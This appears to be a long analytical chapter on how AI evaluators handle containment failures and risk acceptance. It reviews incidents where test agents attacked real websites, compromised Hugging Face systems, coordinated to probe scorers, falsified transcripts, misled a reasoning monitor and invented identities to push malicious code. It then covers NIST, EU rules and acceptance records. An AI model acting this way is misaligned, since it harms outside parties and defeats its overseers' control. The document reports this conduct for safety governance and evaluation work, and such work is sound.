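The review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them, about 1 in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. This is not an estimate of how often a model attacks real systems when it can, because many of the runs may never have given the model a reason to look beyond its assigned target.

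In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe as the four.

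Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. The missing incident and the milder explanation both made the first report more favourable to Anthropic. Anthropic published both corrections itself, but they are a good reason to treat any company's first incident report as provisional.

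Other customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on July 29 of a test in which an OpenAI model had exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August and attributed it to an independent testing company's misconfiguration. After the first two disclosures by AI companies, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they didn't establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures are weaker evidence of a pattern than the same number of unrelated incidents would be, because one defect at one supplier can lead to several disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reasonably calls this a supply-chain problem.

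Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the tested model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. Anthropic wants prompts to give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a false description gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

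### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the incident (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test environment with a separate container for each run, restricted internet access, and an internal service through which agents could install software. The tests came from ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The design relied on agents being unable to use the installation service to reach the internet or communicate across runs, but they could do both. METR's understanding is that the service was not designed to keep different users' activity apart, so OpenAI could probably have discovered the communication problem by testing two runs side by side.

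OpenAI's staff received several warnings:

- *Late May*: an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- *June 27*: a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- *July 5*: after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the installation service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about.
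- *July 7*: OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents regained internet access the next day, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

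By July 7, the isolation no longer met the definition of an assumption, since people had evidence that it had failed. But the remaining danger wasn't an accepted risk either, because the people in charge of the response didn't have all the evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident were unaware of the message exchange and its significance, although another team had seen it in May. An organisation can therefore keep relying on an assumption that some of its staff have already disproved. The June 27 advice to continue comes closest to accepting the risk, but OpenAI doesn't describe any assessment of what the agents might do next.

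Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert on July 19 about attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the intrusion, led OpenAI to the connection. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's installation service in its own investigation. The companies could match their findings only because both had kept records.

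OpenAI had also not checked the tasks well enough. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an unintentionally impossible task. A broken task can therefore create a containment risk as well as a wrong score.

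Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. The difference matters for prevention because moving the answers out of reach would do little to stop an agent investigating the scorer.

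METR's account is independent, but OpenAI set limits on it. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope, so METR can't confirm how staff handled the warnings in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected judgment calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

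OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the installation service from the research environment and shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack. It also plans regular automated attacks on its own controls, stronger monitoring and centralised incident response. The regular attacks are probably the most useful of these for isolation, because each one is a dated test of the claim that agents cannot reach the internet.

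### The AI Security Institute's live-internet runs

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with this setup, in which seven models attempted to break into simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, the institute had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

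Some safeguards remained. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and its security team monitored general network traffic. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But it included no rules for how the agents could use the internet. The runs were not monitored live, and the cyber ranges lacked the fine-grained network controls that the institute used in its other evaluations.

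Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance and harm was narrowly avoided.

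By subtraction, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) contained such actions, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These aren't reliable rates for either model, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that it had left online. The GPT-5.6 Sol run also used an access token that another developer's agent had left.

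The institute had examined the risk of open internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier generations of models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also had not anticipated that agents would use the connection to target real people, and had not thought it clearly necessary to forbid this in models with alignment training. For stronger models, it was therefore relying on an untested assumption about how they would behave. A risk acceptance covers only the harms and systems that someone examined, so introducing a new model can leave an evaluation relying on an assumption again, even if no settings change.

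| | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | The institute's cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | None, apart from software through an internal service | Open |
| Basis for relying on containment | Nobody had checked | Staff had fixed the faults they knew of, without the full evidence | A judgment about earlier models |
| What led to discovery | Another company's disclosure | An alert about a separate attack | An alert about unusual network traffic |
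| Time to discovery | At least six months for the January incident | 12 days, from July 8 to July 20 | At most 3 days |

The institute noticed its problem fastest and stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. Three cases are too few to show that knowingly accepting a risk leads to faster detection, and the alert came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed for the evaluation. The institute now plans live monitoring and will require a justification for each decision to allow internet access. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

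### What a retrospective audit needs

When a supplier discovers a faulty environment, its customers need to know which of their past runs used it. A retrospective audit answers that question, and should also identify the published scores that came from those runs. A score from a supposedly offline test means something different if the agent could search the web. The audit needs five things:

- *Pinned configurations.* The evaluator fixes the exact version of the environment and harness for each run, and records the network access that was actually in force. A record of the intended setting would have been useless in Irregular's case.
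- *Network logs.* Transcripts aren't enough. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.
- *Run identifiers.* These connect each transcript to its configuration and network log. Without a complete list of runs, an auditor can't tell whether the search covered everything.
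- *Retention periods.* Anthropic found the January incident in August. A supplier that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had nothing left to examine.
- *A duty to notify.* Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular. A customer shouldn't have to depend on a supplier's goodwill for this.

Suppose a supplier finds that version 14 of its environment had an open connection. A customer's records show that 600 of its 2,000 past runs used version 14. The network logs show no outside connections in 570 of those, and the logs for the other 30 have expired. Under the fail-closed rule from the leaderboard audit, the 30 count as unknown, not as safe. Without version numbers, the customer would have to investigate all 2,000 runs.

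Even well-resourced investigators struggle to assemble complete records after an incident. OpenAI gave METR a fuller set of transcripts only after METR pointed out gaps in an earlier set, and Anthropic found its missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. Outside review is useful partly because it makes a company check its records before handing them over.

### A contractual right to check

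A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, proposes that testing contracts require the supplier to provide a dated record of every run, including the environment version, network policy, permitted targets, active safeguards and whether other customers shared the system. The supplier would also have to notify customers of any material defect in infrastructure that their runs used, even if it found the defect during someone else's test. Customers could require it to check their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

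The notification clause is broader than a typical incident clause, which applies only if something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. Under a typical clause, a developer whose model had run in Irregular's open environment and done nothing unusual might never learn that the test wasn't offline. SC Media also reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic had described three different scenarios. The two companies may use "scenario" differently, but run records would settle the question.

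The cost depends mostly on when the supplier starts keeping records. If every run already has a version number, a database query can find the affected ones. Otherwise, staff must reconstruct old configurations from whatever records survive, and the team that ran the tests may have lost track of what the harness team changed. Large developers can often get answers through their relationships with suppliers, so smaller customers would gain most from a written right. They would probably also pay for it through higher prices, and small suppliers would find the record-keeping hardest to afford.

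Reading the affected transcripts costs more than finding them. METR's $400,000 of model access is roughly $300 for each of its about 1,300 transcripts, although the money also paid for experiments. Long retention is also a security risk, since the logs may contain stolen credentials and working attack methods. A supplier must also answer one customer without revealing another's tests. The commentary would limit notices to material defects in systems that the customer used. This should prevent many trivial warnings, but it leaves the supplier to decide what is material.

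The supplier would also check the past runs itself, so the customer would still be relying on its word. A stronger clause would let an independent auditor inspect the records. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Few customers could negotiate such access for a routine test, but they could ask for an auditor to recheck a random sample of the runs the supplier had declared unaffected.

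## Accepting a residual risk

A customer who rechecks a sample of a supplier's runs still can't be certain about the rest, and somebody has to decide whether to use the results anyway. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed with a known residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Three other situations can look like risk acceptance to an outsider but don't meet this definition.

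In the first case, nobody knows about the risk. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers, which filter dangerous requests about biology, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its risk verdict from February. If the February reviewers didn't know about the gap, they can't have accepted the risk it created.

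Silence about a risk is hard to distinguish from acceptance. Suppose an engineer writes "some tasks may be in the training data" in the risk register, nobody responds, and the team publishes on schedule. The organisation has tolerated the risk without anyone deciding to accept it.

A company can also disclose a risk without deciding anything about it. When Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, its filing included 94 pages of risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026), Anthropic warned that it measures its pace of development with lagging indicators, so it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. It also acknowledged that its models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Both seriously limit its evaluations. But Infobae points out that companies write such sections mainly so that investors can't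 sue later. A warning to investors doesn't record whether anyone judged the problem tolerable, for which models, or until when.

### Four conditions for a legitimate acceptance

A signature alone is a low bar. A stricter view is that an acceptance is legitimate only if it meets four conditions:

1. The record describes the risk.
2. The person who accepts it has authority over the activity and answers for the consequences.
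3. The record gives the reason.
4. The decision expires.

Nobody can weigh a risk without a description of it, and only someone who can stop an activity can really decide whether it should proceed. Without a stated reason, a later reviewer can't tell whether the decision still makes sense. Pipelines and models also change, so a decision that was right when it was made may be wrong six months later.

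These conditions may be necessary, but they aren't sufficient. A recorded approval doesn't establish that the decision was wise or that the approver understood all the consequences, as Brömme (2026) notes in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a working paper on what records of AI agents' activity can prove.

The condition about description is easy to fail. When the UK AI Security Institute accepted open internet access, for example, it didn't anticipate attacks on real people. No description can list every outcome, so a workable standard is to state the largest effect the acceptance covers and treat anything worse as unaccepted. "Training-data exposure may inflate the score by up to 14 points" meets this standard, while "contamination is possible" does not.

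The people senior enough to stop a test are rarely the ones reading its logs, as OpenAI's response to the July 5 incident showed. It makes sense for the engineer who knows the fault to describe it and for the senior person to decide whether to accept the risk. In a small team, one person may hold both roles. Brömme suggests that small teams can approximate this kind of separation with independent maintainers or an external audit service.

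Recorded reasons can be rationalisations, and a company's lawyers may discourage candid ones because a court could read them later. But even a weak reason gives the next reviewer something to check.

The expiry condition is too strong. A fixed model's score on a fixed set of tasks doesn't become less accurate with time, but the permission to rely on it can go out of date. Some organisations also monitor a system closely enough that a fixed end date adds little. A better condition would require the decision either to expire or to be renewed at set intervals on fresh evidence.

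### When somebody else bears the cost

People can usually accept risks to themselves, but an evaluator's residual risks mostly fall on others. A buyer may choose the wrong model, or an escaped agent may damage a stranger's server.

A strict view of consent would bar the evaluator from accepting these risks, and so from publishing any imperfect test, although an imperfect test is often better than none. Under a US government security control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, senior officials explicitly accept risk to "individuals, other organizations, and the Nation" without asking any of them. The control describes authorisation as a federal responsibility, so the officials' claim to decide for others rests on public office, which companies and non-profits don't hold.

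Whether an evaluator can accept a risk on its own authority depends largely on whether the people at risk can protect themselves. A buyer who learns that a score may be 14 points too high can allow for the error, so an evaluator can reasonably accept that risk alone if it publishes the warning. But if an agent attacks a software project, a caveat on the evaluator's website doesn't help the project's maintainer. For containment risks of this kind, the evaluator should either remove the risk, for example by cutting off internet access, or get approval from an outside body that answers to the public.

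The hardest case is a test that wrongly clears a dangerous model. Members of the public can't discount a score they have never seen, and the developer, not the evaluator, usually decides whether to release the model.

### How a weak test adds to the risk from a model

Evaluation risk is the risk that a test gives a wrong answer, while model risk is the risk that the model causes harm. People can agree about one and disagree about the other. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The model risk may have been acceptable even if the measurement against the threshold was wrong.

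Evaluation risk still feeds into model risk. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

With a test that detects the capability only half the time, the chance that the model has it despite a clean result is 11%. The model is the same in both cases, but releasing it after a clean result is more than twice as risky with the weaker test. Anyone who accepts the weaker test also accepts this extra risk from the model, perhaps without noticing.

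If the developer uses a numerical threshold, the remedy is a wider safety margin before it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR doesn't present as its own ideal, includes a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the test could understate that length of task by a factor *u*, and that further training or new tools could extend it by a factor *g* before the next test. The developer should then act as if the model had reached the threshold once

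measured length ≥ 8 hours / (*u* × *g*).

With *u* = 2 and *g* = 1.5, that point is 2.7 hours. If a better test reduces *u* to 1.2, the point rises to 4.4 hours, so a developer that improves its tests can safely go further before it has to add safeguards.

A margin can't make up for a very poor measurement. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 24, depending on how it counts cheated attempts. To allow for that much uncertainty, a developer with an eight-hour threshold would have to act when the estimate reached 20 minutes, so fixing the test would make more sense than applying the margin.

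### Authorisation in US federal agencies

Information security has long had a formal procedure for this decision. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) gives the procedure's purpose as accountability, because a senior official, the authorising official, must determine whether the risk from operating a system is acceptable. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* describes someone who can "formally assume responsibility for operating an information system at an acceptable level of risk".

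The official bases the decision on an authorisation package, which contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a plan of action and milestones. The plan of action and milestones lists the corrections that the system's owner plans to make. Because these corrections address weaknesses the assessors found, NIST moved the document from the authorisation step to the assessment step.

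Under NIST's framework, the authorising official is "the only person who can accept risk", and this responsibility "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization". The system's owner can recommend accepting more risk, and a designated representative can help work out a response. The official consults the senior person responsible for risk across the organisation, then authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation comes with terms and conditions and usually a termination date.

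Under NIST's process, weaknesses that someone will repair go into the plan of action. Weaknesses that the official accepts stay in the assessment reports, and the organisation monitors them for changes in threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. When assessors recheck a repaired control, they add the new findings without changing the original ones. Evaluators should update their own registers the same way, because overwriting an entry erases the record of what people knew when they made a decision.

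An agency can drop the termination date if its monitoring is good enough to support what NIST calls ongoing authorisation. The official must then review the risk at a set frequency and can withdraw the authorisation. For other systems, reauthorisation can be time-driven or event-driven, according to the software company Rise8's summary of the policy.

For an evaluation pipeline, the nearest equivalent to the authorising official is whoever can stop the result from being used. The authorising official's role has a built-in conflict of interest, because under the CA-6 control these officials oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. A failure would therefore harm them, but they also have a reason to keep the system running.

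### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led its drafting assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories must first define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They then determine whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". They "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if all the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must add mitigations, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

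The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. Capabilities may improve after the assessment, and people may circumvent or disable the mitigations. The third kind is evaluation risk, for which the Code's examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under-elicitation means that a test fails to draw out everything the model can do. To allow for historical accuracy, a developer has to keep count of how often its assessments turned out to be wrong, and Anthropic's downgraded February verdict belongs in that count.

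The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". This is understandable, since nobody knows the right number. But two developers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions and both comply. The main check is that signatories must give the EU's AI Office their report on each model, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise.

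That report covers most of the four conditions. It must explain why the risks are acceptable, including the margins, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. For its most capable models, a signatory normally has to update the report at least every six months. The signatory must update it sooner if the justification no longer holds, for example because the model has changed, a similar model has caused a serious incident, or new findings undermine the external validity of its evaluations.

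The Code is less strict than NIST's framework about who signs off on a residual risk. It divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and spreads these across the board, executives and auditors. None of the four is responsibility for accepting a risk, and a company can describe how it reached a decision without naming who made it. The Code is stricter on conflicts of interest, though. To benefit from its presumption of compliance, a larger signatory must give risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products.

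### What developers commit to

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes the company's current procedure. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. That sentence mentions no individual, whereas NIST specifies the "only person who can accept risk". The word "may" also leaves open whether the two groups review every case.

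In the post, OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment (roughly, its tendency to behave as intended) to prevent harm. It therefore relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also acknowledges that monitors work less well when a model's written reasoning leaves out its intentions. Cutting off the internet avoids a risk that the AI Security Institute had accepted. Reducing a risk can also take substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

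As that title suggests, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that defines its thresholds while its Astra model was close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the same year. New evidence can justify a new threshold, but a risk accepted under the old one isn't automatically accepted under the new one. A record should therefore cite the version of the rules that the signer applied.

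Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning serious undiscovered problems with how a model behaves across most situations, is "very unlikely". Each of the four supporting arguments reaches a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This could undermine the evidence from both its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones.

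Outside reviewers can test such reasoning, within limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research, and it published that review alongside findings on how quickly Anthropic's development is accelerating.

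Anthropic redacted a lot from those findings, and its explanation is closer to a real acceptance than most corporate statements are. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, wrote, "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The statement therefore includes a described risk, a named senior person and a reason, but no expiry date. It says only that Anthropic is "continuing to assess the pros and cons".

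A larger dispute is over what happens when a developer can't show that a risk is acceptable. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in that situation. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and Infobae reports that it recently delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its security. But without a fixed rule, more depends on the quality of each decision to accept a risk.

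Anthropic also has something like NIST's plan of action. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists former goals with their target dates and status. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It set a target date of January 1, 2027, and marked the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. Unlike an entry in a NIST plan, this goal starts from something Anthropic wanted to build rather than a weakness that an assessor found, so readers can't use it to find out which known weaknesses remain.

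### An acceptance record for training-data exposure

Brömme suggests that a record of how an organisation treats a risk could include an identifier, likelihood, impact, owner, treatment, due date and residual risk. If the organisation accepts the risk, the record also needs to state the evidence, the people who bear the consequences, the alternatives, the conditions of acceptance, and the events that would reopen the decision. The entry below uses invented results for the evaluation of Model M on 200 security repair tasks.

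| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | TD-07, version 1, under version 3 of the evaluation policy |
| Risk | Model M may have trained on the published repairs for 140 of the 200 tasks |
| Evidence | M passed 86 of those 140 tasks (61%) and 34 of the 60 tasks that appeared after its training data ends (57%). The gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +20 |
| Largest effect covered | The overall score of 60% is 14 points too high (a 20-point effect on 70% of the tasks) |
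| Who bears the cost | Buyers who use the score to choose a model |
| Alternative considered | Report only the 60 newer tasks. This would widen the margin of error from about ±7 to ±13 points |
| Decision and reason | Accept. The score is for rough screening, and buyers can discount it |
| Conditions | Publish both pass rates next to the overall score. Don't rank M above a model that scores within 14 points of it |
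| Accepted by | The head of evaluations, with name and date |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the task set |
| Expires | Six months after the decision |
| Triggers for earlier review | M changes, someone shows that M can reproduce a repair from memory, or anyone wants to use the score for a decision about safety |

The 14-point limit assumes that the older and newer tasks are equally difficult. If the newer ones are easier, the real effect of exposure could be larger, so the evaluator should check this before anyone signs.

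The alternatives field prevents people from treating acceptance as the only option. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, chose to avoid the same risk, contamination. They test models on published safety questions but leave those results out of the overall score, which counts only reworded questions and simulated scenarios. This reduces their exposure to contamination but introduces another source of error, because a changed question may no longer test the same harm. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled changes preserved the harm that the original question tested.

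### Whether acceptance becomes a ritual

Signing off on a risk takes minutes and repairing it can take weeks, so a team under pressure has a reason to accept risks it could fix. The paperwork may even make things worse by making inaction look diligent. NIST's procedure has a version of this problem. The organisation tracks a planned repair in its plan of action, but if the official accepts the weakness instead, the organisation no longer has to repair it and only has to monitor it.

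Expiry dates counter this because doing nothing has a consequence again every few months. They fail if people renew everything by default, but an auditor can measure that. Brömme proposes a coverage ratio for agents' records, which is the share of expected events that somebody recorded. The same ratio works for reviews. If 40 acceptances expired last year and 30 got a review, coverage is 75%. The auditor has to count the 40 from the expiry dates in the register, because a count of completed reviews would leave out the missed ones. High coverage doesn't prove that the reviews were good, and 30 renewals without any new evidence would be a bad sign.

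Triggers catch changes that happen between dates. METR's example framework has developers retest a model after every doubling of effective compute, after each further phase of training, and before giving it new tools. A similar rule at the AI Security Institute would have required a new decision about internet access before it ran more capable models. But a trigger works only if someone notices the event. NIST warns that changes by external providers can be hard to detect, and a company that hosts a model could update it without telling the evaluator.

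The strongest safeguard is probably to limit who may accept which risks, so that the most dangerous risks are the hardest to accept. Rules for defence systems and medical devices already base this authority on the severity of the risk. For evaluations, it should depend on the direction of the error as well as its size. An engineer could accept a little random noise in a score. If exposure to training data might inflate the result of a test for dangerous skills, the error is on the side of caution, and the head of evaluations could accept it. If the same test might miss a dangerous skill, the decision should go to the person who can stop the release.

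Escalation also has a drawback, since an executive who receives 60 risk acceptances before a release will probably sign most of them unread. An organisation can avoid this by letting junior staff decide whether to accept minor risks and by capping the number of major risks it will accept per release. Once the cap is reached, the team has to fix one major risk before anyone can accept another.

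## Stating what a result does not show

An executive who accepts that Model M's score may be 14 points too high also has to tell buyers how to read the published score. Besides the margin of error, buyers need non-claims, which are explicit statements of conclusions the evidence doesn't support. A buyer who knows only the margin can still draw a conclusion about something the test never measured.

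Reports often mix non-claims with other kinds of statement. The examples below are for M's score of 60% on 200 security repair tasks.

| Statement | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | A fact about the method | Each task text describes the bug |
| Caveat | A weakening of the claim | The score could be about 7 points higher or lower |
| Non-claim | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | The score doesn't show that M can find bugs, because each task text describes the bug |
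| Legal disclaimer | An attempt to limit the publisher's responsibility | The publisher accepts no liability for decisions that use this score |

A limitation and a non-claim can concern the same fact. A specialist who reads that each task text describes the bug will work out that the score is not evidence about the ability to find bugs. A buyer may not, and the non-claim gives them that conclusion. A legal disclaimer, by contrast, would apply just as well if the score were perfect, so it gives readers no information about the evidence.

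A statement of what a result does not show is useful if it identifies an inference that readers are likely to make and the missing evidence needed to support it. "This score does not show that M can run a company" is true but not useful, because no buyer would conclude that from 200 bug repairs. "Results may not generalise" is not useful either, because it specifies neither a particular inference nor which further test would help.

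### Inferences that readers actually draw

METR's time-horizon chart covers only programming and AI research tasks. It doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover, but many people have misread it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, and worried readers who cite it as evidence of a coming catastrophe. Some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments.

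One of the chart's main authors responded with a list of eleven points in January 2026 (METR (2026)). Some of the points are limitations. For example, a different way of averaging the human completion times would raise the averages by about 25%. Others are good non-claims:

- *A 50% time horizon of X hours doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than X hours.* Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. To estimate the time saved, researchers would need records of how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its work.
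- *METR's data can't give a 99% time horizon.* That would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, every model might top out at 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

The author also lists the conclusions he still supports, which readers need as much as the non-claims. The main one is that time horizons double every six to seven months over the long run, which would bring them to a month of human work in 2030. This estimate may also need updating, because he reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, while his long-run rate implies less than threefold growth. Measurement error could explain part of the difference.

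The list came nine months after the paper. An evaluator could catch many misreadings earlier by showing a draft to a few intended readers and asking what they would do with the result.

### Four common invalid steps

Finding no cheating doesn't show that none occurred, because reviewers may have missed some. If reviewers read *n* transcripts, catch a share *s* of any cheating (their sensitivity), and find none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 / (*n* × *s*). For 1,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.6% if the reviewers catch half of the cheating and 1.5% if they catch a fifth. If nobody has measured *s*, the evaluator can't state a limit. Even a rough measurement may not help much. In the leaderboard audit, Yang and colleagues could only place their scorer's sensitivity for GPT-4.1 between 1% and 91%. An evaluator who has measured *s* could write, "Reviewers who caught half of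 the known cases found no cheating in 1,000 transcripts, so the rate is probably below 0.6%, if new cases are as easy to spot as the known ones."

A clean result is even harder to interpret if the model might be hiding its behaviour. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) notes that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because they may have learned to evade detection. The reassurance seems limited to me, since catching careless misbehaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch careful misbehaviour. But the warning is sound, and METR adds that distinguishing better behaviour from better evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

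Evaluators also present a score measured under one budget as the most a model can achieve. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory errors in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. An evaluator could instead write the narrower sentence "With this harness and 10 million tokens per attempt, M solved 20% of the tasks, and its score was still rising with the budget."

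Completing a task doesn't establish a lower bound on a model's capability if the model cheated, although Barnett and Thiergart write that it "conclusively establishes" the capability. They also describe a way to get something like an upper bound. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out dangerous capabilities, their failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. They don't think current evaluations meet this standard.

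A risk can also be serious when the score is low, so OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success. For example, if each attempt costs $50 and 2% succeed, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many attackers can easily afford. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success.

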